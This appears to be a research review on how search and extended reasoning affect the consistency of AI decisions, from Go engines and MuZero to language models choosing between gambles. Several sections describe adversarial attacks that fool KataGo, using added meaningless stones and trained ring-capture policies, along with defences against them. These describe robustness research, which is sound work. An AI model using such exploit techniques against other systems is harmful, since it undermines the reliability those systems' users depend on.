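An agent can overestimate the value of the option it picks and still have picked the best one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, separates overestimation from regret, which it defines to depend only on whether the decision maker picked the truly best option. When all the options are equally good, the overestimate is at its largest but the regret is zero. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent knows nothing else, picking the highest is still the best it can do, so the winner's curse makes it overconfident without making it play worse.

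The choice of move also suffers when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a network correctly values one move at 0.60, while its estimates of the other moves, all truly worth 0.50, have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Any one of the other moves will look better than the good move 16 percent of the time. With ten other moves, at least one will look better 82 percent of the time, and with a hundred it is practically certain. In this case, a search that considers more moves chooses worse. If mirroring the board changes the errors, the search may also choose different wrong moves on the original and mirrored boards.

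Selection can do harm even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a proposed change that would make a system worse by an amount e, where the measurement of its effect has a random error of standard deviation e. If the system accepts the change only when it appears to help, the average error among accepted changes is about 1.53e. On average, an accepted change therefore looks like a gain of about 0.5e but is a loss of e. A search that drops its first choice only when another option looks better selects for errors in a similar way.

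Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the optimizer's curse by combining each estimate with a prior expectation of the option's value. Ben-Haim notes that this removes the curse but asks where the necessary probabilities should come from. In programs like MuZero, the policy prior provides some of this correction by making the search slower to favour moves to which it assigns low probability.

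### When averaging fails to cancel errors

Silver and colleagues' answer to this problem was that AlphaZero averages its evaluations instead of taking the highest. How well that works depends on how far the errors of different positions go together. Suppose n evaluations each have an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

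s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ρ is zero, the average error approaches zero as n grows, but if ρ is 0.5, its standard deviation never falls below about 0.71s, however many positions the search evaluates. Averaging therefore doesn't remove errors that neighbouring positions tend to share, like the one about exposed kings.

An error that affects every option equally does not harm the choice, and it weakens the optimizer's curse. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is either too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always match, in which case the average overestimate disappears.

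Search is harmful when an error affects all the positions below one move but not those below another. Averaging cancels the independent errors below each move but leaves the shared one, and the agent picks the move whose shared error raises its score the most. With ten equally good moves, a correlation of 0.5 among the errors below each move, and no correlation between moves, the chosen move remains overrated by about 1.54 × 0.71s, or 1.1s, no matter how long the search runs.

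### Artificial games in which looking further hurts

Showing that search causes an error, rather than just failing to correct it, requires a case where the same evaluator does better with less search. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), Beal, Nau and Pearl found such cases in the early 1980s. They studied artificial board-splitting games, in which each move discards part of a board until only one square remains, marked as a win or a loss. The designer marks the squares at random, so the result of one line of play carries no information about the results of neighbouring lines. In these games, deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

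In a simplified game with two moves per position, a position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. To recognise a lost position, the search must therefore evaluate both of the next positions correctly, which roughly doubles its chance of a mistake. A won position needs only one winning move, so having a second gives some protection against error. But 76 percent of won positions have only one if 61.8 percent of all positions are won for the player to move, which is the proportion that stays the same from one level of the tree to the next. In those positions, the search usually misses the win if the evaluator misjudges the position after the winning move.

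Suppose the evaluator is wrong about 5 percent of positions at every depth, and its errors are independent. Errors can spread at each step back up the tree, so the search is wrong about 7 percent of positions after looking two moves ahead (one by each side), 11 percent after four, and 15 percent after six.

Search reduces the evaluator's errors instead of enlarging them if nearby positions tend to have the same winner. When both moves from a won position also win, the search misses the win only if it misjudges both. Two moves of lookahead then cut the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent or less.

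Nguyen and Ramanujan describe a 2010 analysis in which Nau and colleagues traced the pathology to three properties of a game and its evaluator:

- **Branching.** More moves per position mean more chances to misjudge one of them.
- **Local similarity.** The effect is strongest when the values of nearby positions have little to do with each other.
- **Granularity.** An evaluator with only a few possible scores is more prone to the effect, plausibly because it gives doubtful positions the same weight as certain ones.

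Nau and colleagues found that the effect was not widespread in real games, although it could occur in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Other work found that correlation between the values of sibling positions was enough to eliminate it in minimax. So search benefits when neighbouring positions have similar true values, but it suffers if the evaluator makes similar errors on them.

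Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search could fail in the same way. They used UCT, a common version without a policy prior, and designed games in which they knew the true value of every position. In a lost position, every move loses. In a won position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability they call the critical rate. A won position therefore has no losing moves at a critical rate of 0 and only one winning move at a critical rate of 1.

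They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They imitated a real evaluator by drawing scores at random from those Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

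They also proved that UCT can fail like this with a perfect evaluator. The table compares the positions that follow a good first move with those that follow a bad one, in a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The first column gives the number of levels below each move, and the others give the share of positions that are truly won for the player who made the move.

| Levels below the move | After the good move | After the bad move |
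|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |

The gap halves at each level while the number of positions doubles. A search that explores evenly therefore gives most of its weight to deep positions, where the two moves look almost alike. Averaged over all positions down to level 3, the gap is 27 percentage points, but down to level 10 it is about half a point. Small differences in which positions the search has reached can then determine which move it chooses. The evaluator makes no mistakes here, so the harm comes entirely from including bad replies in the average.

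The proof requires an extremely high exploration constant, at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N nodes, which is about 330 for only 100 nodes. But the effect also appeared in experiments at much lower settings, and positions with dangerously high critical rates are common in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates with deep Stockfish searches and found rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled.

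Match results and consistency checks for AlphaZero and Leela suggest that modern chess engines play better when they think for longer, and none of the evidence above shows that they play worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether longer search worsens play in real games, and they saw few signs of this when they ran UCT on the original board-splitting games. A policy prior should also reduce the problem by steering the search away from bad replies.

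### Searching inside a learned model

Because MuZero learns its model of the game, its search can exploit errors in that model as well as errors in the evaluator. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the model's errors on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for many sequences of actions with the reward each sequence actually earned.

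The error was close to zero for short action sequences that the agent would choose itself. It grew as the sequences became longer and less likely under the agent's policy. The model had learned from data the agent gathered by acting, so it had learned little about the results of actions the agent rarely took. In the pole-balancing and landing tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can add, because a deeper search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

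He and his colleagues then tested planning directly. To isolate the model, they replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. When they also removed the policy prior, so that the search could explore freely, planning worked somewhat in pole balancing but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning beat the prior alone in pole balancing and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In pole balancing, they confirmed that the prior led the search towards sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

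This result fits Hamrick and colleagues' explanation of why breadth-first search did poorly, although that search also did poorly with a perfect simulator. But the complete MuZero agents that He and colleagues trained, with their value networks in place, scored substantially higher than their priors alone. Planning with an imperfect model can therefore still be worthwhile if the search stays close to what the agent already knows.

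Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) offer a more favourable account in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a network that turned its hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. The pictures became blurrier as the model predicted further ahead, especially in the Atari games. In Gomoku, the search continued past the end of the game because the model has no rule that stops it there. But the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game was over, so these impossible positions did little damage.

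They then checked whether averaging reduces the errors. For Go, Gomoku and Pong, they averaged the model's values over 1, 15 or 30 successive prediction steps and compared the result with the average of values computed from the real positions. In Go, the error was much lower for 15 or 30 steps than for one, probably because the model overestimated some values and underestimated others. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, the number of steps made almost no difference. The error stayed within limits, but it was a consistent overestimate or underestimate, which averaging can't remove.

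Guei and colleagues also argue theoretically that the search still settles on the best action as long as the average error in each action's estimated value shrinks to zero. They support this condition with their measurements in Go and Gomoku but don't prove it. The measurements also appear to follow the moves the agent played in games rather than the lines a search picks for their high estimates, so they leave out the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse.

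Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations in five games. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with more search, and Pong scores stayed near the maximum throughout. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which is evidence of search doing harm in real games rather than artificial ones. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors caused the decline, but they measured the effect of averaging only in the three games where the model was more reliable. Breakout and Ms. Pacman are also single-player games, so no opponent's turn pushes the estimates back down.

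### Meaningless stones

The best evidence on how search handles deliberately chosen positions comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a board and capture the opponent's groups by surrounding them. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for positions in which adding one or two stones that make no difference to the game would mislead a program.

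Lan and colleagues mainly attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their judge was KataGo with 800 simulations, given the best move from the original position. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the judge's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. An attack on the evaluation succeeded if the target's estimate for the altered position was wrong by at least 50 points. An attack on the move succeeded if the target chose a move that lowered the chance of winning by at least 50 points. The table shows the percentage of 19 AlphaGo Zero games in which they found at least one successful attack. One simulation means using the network without search.

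| Simulations | Evaluation, one stone | Evaluation, two stones | Move, one stone | Move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

A little search made KataGo's moves easier to attack. With one added stone, the attack succeeded in 16 of 19 games against the network alone and in all 19 against a search of five simulations. It needed an average of about 3,300 evaluations of the target against the search, compared with 18,300 against the network alone. This may be because the network alone chooses moves with its policy prior, while a search also relies on the value network, which was easier to mislead. Against 50 simulations, the attack succeeded in only 4 of the 19 games. These results come from a small sample.

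These are failures of presentation invariance if the stones really are meaningless. Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and agreed that 90 percent of the changes made no difference. They could identify all the bad moves that networks made without search, but only 70 percent of the bad moves they made with search, which were subtler.

Lan and colleagues also found a partial fix that needed no lookahead. The network's input includes the recent moves, and many attacks worked because the network relied too heavily on the last one, even though the order of the moves was irrelevant. When the researchers averaged the policy prior over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the network's moves fell from 84 to 58 percent, compared with 79 percent against KataGo with 25 simulations.

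### A blind spot that survives millions of simulations

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to beat KataGo using only legal moves. Each adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It remained so weak at Go that even amateurs could beat it.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against the network without search. A small amount of search corrected this mistake, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits (roughly, simulations) per move.

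A second adversary was much harder to stop. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, then lowered its estimate suddenly, often just one move before the capture. An opponent's move can't lower an exact evaluation, so such a sudden drop means the earlier estimates were badly wrong.

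This adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of another 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Raising the search more than two thousandfold increased KataGo's share of wins only from 2.7 to 28 percent. KataGo did worst without search, so search did not cause this failure.

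Even that improvement might not come from better judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings. To rule out these explanations, a Go expert on the team took ten games KataGo had lost and identified the last position in each from which it could still have won. At 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in five at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. So enough search does correct the misjudgement in many positions.

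The adversary could partly make up for this by setting deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in games against a weaker search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

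The formula for correlated errors suggests why. Until a line of search reaches the capture, nearly every position along it contains the same ring, and the same network misjudges that ring each time. Averaging a million of these evaluations does not direct more of the search toward the capture.

Humans can exploit the weakness too. After studying the adversary's games, the team's expert beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each without computer help. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

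### Attempts to train the weakness away

Training is another possible way to remove the blind spot. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered much of its success after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but the next attacker could usually find a slightly different ring that worked. The table gives the win rates of the strongest attackers at different amounts of search. The attackers differ between versions of KataGo, so the rows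 don't form a single trend.

| KataGo's training against the ring attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Some positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Some positions (May 2023) | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| More positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Search and training complement each other to some extent. Training lowered attackers' win rates at high search and increased the computation they needed to succeed. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the version from the nine rounds, raising KataGo's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the computation the attack required. Still, that attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits after using less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

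Search was more effective against other weaknesses. One attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which brought a dead group back to life. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell much faster than that of the ring attacks as visits increased.

Tseng and colleagues' last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new version played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. Having ruled out the type of network as the cause, they suspect self-play training. A program that plays only copies of itself may learn a flawed way of judging whether a group is safe and never face an opponent that exploits the flaw.

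## The case that extended reasoning steadies a language model's choices

A language model's reasoning relies on the same network that made its quick judgement, as KataGo's search does. But reasoning can replace that judgement with a calculation, while a Go search can do so only where it reaches the end of the game.

On this account, the model first picks out the relevant quantities, such as payoffs and probabilities. It then applies a rule to them and gives the answer the rule favours. Two wordings of the same problem contain the same quantities, so they should lead to the same answer.

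Suppose a model can take $3,500 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $5,000. One can also state this choice as a loss: the model receives $5,000 and must then either give back $1,500 or accept a 20 percent chance of losing all of it. A quick judgement might like "for certain" in the gain version and dislike "give back" in the loss version. A model that calculates expected payoffs gets the same figures from both:

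| Wording | Gamble | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Loss | 5,000 − 0.2 × 5,000 = 4,000 | 5,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 |

It therefore takes the gamble both times. Other rules can produce equally consistent choices. A model that always picked the option with the better worst case, rather than the higher expected payoff, would take the $3,500 under both wordings. The mechanism fails if the wording hides one of the quantities or changes which rule the model applies.

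### Three gambles and twenty models

Ge and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of reasoning and conversational models on choices like this. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
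| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. The researchers swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. In some questions they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This made 324 questions, and they asked every model each one ten times.

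Researchers compared the models with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Across the questions, the choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for four conversational models and only 0.14 for people.

To measure consistency, let p be the share of a model's ten answers that choose option A. For each question, the researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest p across the variations, such as the two orders. They then averaged these differences:

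consistency = 1 − average of (highest p − lowest p).

Order affected the conversational models far more than the reasoning models, but the formula somewhat exaggerates this gap because it also penalises random answers. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin should score 1, but with ten answers per order it would average about 0.82. The conversational models were less decisive, so this lowers their scores more. It probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since Ge and colleagues found that taking 50 samples instead of ten made little difference to their results.

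Their measure of gain-loss framing has a more serious problem. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so the two versions of a pair are not two wordings of one choice. An agent that maximises expected payoff should prefer an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 3,500, but prefer a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000. The framing score rewards this switch from the gamble to the sure amount. A cautious agent might choose the sure amount both times. It could satisfy all four axioms of expected-utility theory and still score zero on this pair. High framing scores therefore show that reasoning models follow expected payoffs, but not that they ignore wording.

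The score may also overstate how consistent people are, because a group that splits evenly on both versions gets a perfect score. People scored closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones.

The lists of past payoffs raise a similar difficulty. They changed the choices of the leading reasoning models only moderately, but they changed those of conversational models and many open reasoning models a lot. However, a list of 20 payoffs doesn't carry the same information as a stated probability. In about 9 percent of such lists, the 80 percent gamble will have paid less than 3,500 on average. For the pair with nearly equal chances, either option is about equally likely to have paid more. A model that calculates correctly from the list should therefore sometimes change its answer.

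Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to the payoff maximiser, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models.

This result may not count against the idea that calculation steadies choices, because the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could name its choice first and justify it afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explanations given before a choice from those given after it. They also suggest that when asked to explain, a model without training in mathematical reasoning may write more without calculating better.

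Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for conclusions about choice in general. The researchers also modelled the pairs on classic problems in which people depart from expected utility, which they say probably explains the very low figure for people. Because their standard is risk-neutral, they also count coherent risk aversion as an error.

### The same outcomes in different words

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of framing while keeping the outcomes the same. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, in which someone asks whether to take a step that might not work out. One version of the prompt gave the chance of success, such as 60 percent, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 40 percent. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

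Across seven models, the answer changed in 32.4 percent of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, were no better than average, at 33.4 and 32.6 percent. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and answers switched between yes and no in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Most of the scenarios didn't say how much each outcome was worth to the person asking, so a model could extract the probability correctly and still be unable to calculate a payoff.

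In a follow-up with three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the rate of changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the rate at which the models' answers differed when identical prompts were repeated. Telling the models to work out the missing probability and rely on the underlying odds cut it only to 22.8 percent.

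This may mean that the models often fail to extract the quantities, even when finding the missing number takes only one subtraction. However, stating both probabilities in a common form also makes the two prompts much more alike, so some of that improvement doesn't require better reasoning. The instruction's weaker effect is more informative because these models could do the subtraction, but the wording still influenced their advice after the researchers told them to ignore it.

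### The axioms with thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because they could switch thinking on and off in the same models, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They turned each axiom of expected-utility theory into a test:

| Axiom | What the model did | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Chose between two options, shown in both orders | Calling them incomparable, or changing its choice with the order |
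| Transitivity | Compared all three pairs among three options | Preferences that ran in a circle |
| Continuity | Chose between $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100 percent | Switching more than once |
| Independence | Compared two gambles, then the same two mixed with a third | Reversing its preference |

Models with thinking enabled passed more often, but the completeness test largely measures position bias. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, which turns the continuity example into arithmetic. If the chance of $30 is p, the gamble is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so the model should switch at p = 0.5. Passing these two tests shows that thinking helps a model pursue a stated goal, which is a weaker result than showing that it has coherent preferences of its own.

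In a separate experiment, Tak and colleagues gave models no goal and had them choose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble worth 5 to 15 percent more or less on average. Without thinking, the models' willingness to gamble often hardly depended on which option was worth more. With thinking, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where the two were worth the same. The proposed mechanism predicts this switch, and here the model chose the rule without being given one.

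Even with thinking, models' choices sometimes departed from expected payoff. In another test, the model chose one of two urns and won money if it drew a red ball. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in unknown proportions. If there is no reason to expect one colour over the other, both urns offer an even chance, yet most models almost always chose the known one, far more often than people do. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent.

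This ambiguity aversion isn't necessarily incoherent. A model might expect fewer red balls in the unknown urn, or it might rate the urns equally and always break the tie the same way without lowering its expected winnings. A stricter test would repeat the choice with black as the winning colour. A model that still preferred the known urn would be acting as if red and black each had less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn.

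The model's prices showed a clearer fault. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which the model would sell small items such as mugs and notebooks, and the highest price at which it would buy them. Even with thinking on, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89. A trader could use it as a money pump by repeatedly selling it an item at the higher price and buying the item back at the lower one, making $2.72 each time. People usually err the other way and ask more for what they own than they would pay for it, which makes them trade too little but doesn't expose them to this loss.

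### Reasoning from an irrelevant premise

Tak and colleagues also found that thinking made models respond more strongly to emotional prompts. Qwen3 stopped gambling almost entirely when told to pretend to be afraid, even mildly afraid.

In one transcript, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and an action that had a 25 percent chance of saving five lives and would otherwise save three. The second option saves more lives whatever happens. The model correctly calculated that it would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose to save one, reasoning that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty. The model extracted the right quantities, but the prompt changed the rule it used to choose between the options.

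A user who asks for a frightened answer may want one, so following the instruction isn't always a mistake. But emotional prompts made the models' preferences less coherent as well as different. The models' scores on the axioms fell slightly, and stronger emotions caused larger drops.

The effect also appears when the prompt doesn't ask the model to play a role. Reasoning can lead a model to use irrelevant material as well as to discard it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how accounts that happened to be in the context affected Qwen3-32B's decisions. Positive accounts raised the share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points without thinking and by 55 points with it. Negative accounts lowered the share by 24 points without thinking and by 30 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

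### Is it the thinking or the training?

A reasoning model differs from a conversational one in what it learned as well as in what it writes before answering. Ge and colleagues looked at this with three pairs of open models from the same families. They fitted a simple model of choice to each,

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [u(A) − u(B)])),

where u is the fitted value of an option and β measures decisiveness. A model with β near zero chooses almost at random, while a high β means it nearly always picks the option it values more. The researchers capped β at 1,000. These are the results for gambles with stated probabilities:

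| Conversational and reasoning versions | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct → Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct → Olmo-3-7B-Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the models. Their comparison holds the model family fixed, but this training also teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

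Olmo 3's developers released intermediate versions, so its β can be compared across training stages. After the first stage of fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate examples, the 7-billion-parameter Think model already had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. Reinforcement learning came later, so it can't have been the main cause of these values. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of the later stages. But when the gambles appeared as lists of past payoffs, the same model's β for gains rose from 22 to 1,000 during the second stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

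The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B started from that same first-stage Think checkpoint. After its own first stage of fine-tuning, its β on stated gambles was only 309 for gains and 130 for losses. It had lost much of the benefit of its earlier reasoning training, either because it no longer reasoned before answering or because the new training overwrote what it had learned.

Some kinds of coherence need neither search nor extended reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, a conversational model, divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. Its average score exceeded 0.997 in every domain, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all the choices. People in comparable experiments did worse. Choosing between only two goods gives an agent few chances to contradict itself, but Buchanan and Foster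 also found highly transitive choices in models that answered in a single token. They leave open whether those preferences persist when a model deliberates at length.

### Capability, thinking and position bias

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. In a second experiment, the models chose between two professional tasks and began the one they had picked. The researchers counted how often preferences among three options formed a circle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. For the questions, models that scored higher on a general index of capability tended to have fewer circles (r = −0.67).

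Part of this trend comes from position bias. Wang and colleagues randomised which option came first, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose at random. Two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are circular, so a quarter of that model's triples would be circular. When they removed the models with strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 across 14 models. For professional tasks it was −0.25 across 13 models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

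They regard the unfiltered results as more representative because circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable if the question is how a model behaves in use. But the remedy depends on the cause. Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results can cancel a position bias, but it can't remove stable circular preferences.

Reasoning and capability are hard to separate in this experiment because the six least capable models never reasoned before answering, while the six most capable always did or could decide to. The capability scores also reflected the reasoning setting used in the experiment, so they may include some of the benefit of reasoning.

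The position biases are more informative. The table gives each group's average bias as the chance that a model would pick its favoured position if it rated both options equally.

| Experiment | Models that think always or when needed | Models that never think |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 63% | 79% |
| Professional tasks | 64% | 92% |

Capability doesn't seem to explain this difference. Seven of the models had middling capability scores, between 37 and 47. On the chess-style Elo scale that Wang and colleagues used, the three without reasoning had an average position bias of 194 points on questions and 385 on tasks, compared with 83 and 66 for the four with reasoning. This suggests that reasoning reduces position bias even among models of similar ability, but the seven models came from several developers, so differences in training could also explain the gap.

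### What a same-model comparison would need

A clean test would use the same model throughout and vary only whether it uses extended reasoning. It would present every choice in both orders and several wordings, and repeat each version often enough to separate the effect of wording from random variation. The prompts would not specify what to maximise.

Switching thinking off may put a reasoning model at an unusual disadvantage, because it was trained to rely on thinking. Researchers would therefore also need a conversational model built on the same base network, and would test both models with and without written reasoning. If thinking makes choices steadier, it should help both models, but if training is responsible, the reasoning model should be steadier than the conversational model even when both answer at once.

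The test should also check that the answer follows from the reasoning. In one of Tak and colleagues' transcripts, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. One way to check is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) inserted reasoning that gave priority to protecting someone, and this made models more likely to choose the protective option. But in a separate comparison on 285 prompts, setting the same models to think harder did not consistently have that effect.

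*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the same models' moral verdicts with thinking on and off. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) makes the same comparison for open reasoning models' decisions to refuse or comply with requests. Turning thinking on left 70 to 97 percent of these refusal decisions unchanged, and no model became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Training therefore seems to settle most refusal decisions before the model starts to write.

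### Tests on late-2026 models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had four recent models choose between an even chance of winning 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They asked about each amount 50 times and estimated the point at which each model switched to the sure option. They then varied the presentation in ways that shouldn't matter. The table shows, in tokens, the standard deviation of the switching point when the question was repeated, then the largest difference each kind of change produced.

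| Model | Same prompt | Rewording | Added remark | Order | Offers together or apart | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for rewordings and added remarks exclude the 20% of variants with the most extreme results. Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's discussion of these figures calls it the most stable. The other three were almost perfectly stable.

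Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected value. But the four models ran with their default reasoning settings, and users can't switch reasoning off in several of them, so the results can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

A second experiment addressed that question more directly by testing 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with built-in reasoning off. Stability still improved across generations, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. The average switching point of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5, because offers came in whole tokens and it would refuse 9 but could accept 10.

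Half of the prompts asked the models to explain their thinking in their visible answers before choosing. The older models' choices were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned first, or when they saw all the sure amounts together. Reasoning first made little difference to the newest models' choices. One explanation is that written reasoning helps a model with a calculation it can't yet do in a single pass, and that later training makes the writing unnecessary for a gamble this easy. Training may have built the benefits of search into MuZero's policy prior in a similar way.

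Invariance on one small gamble doesn't mean a model always maximises expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral in gambles worth $10 on average, but in gambles worth $10 million on average it would accept a sure amount about 8 percent below the expected payoff. This need not be inconsistent, because the size of the stakes is a legitimate reason to choose differently.

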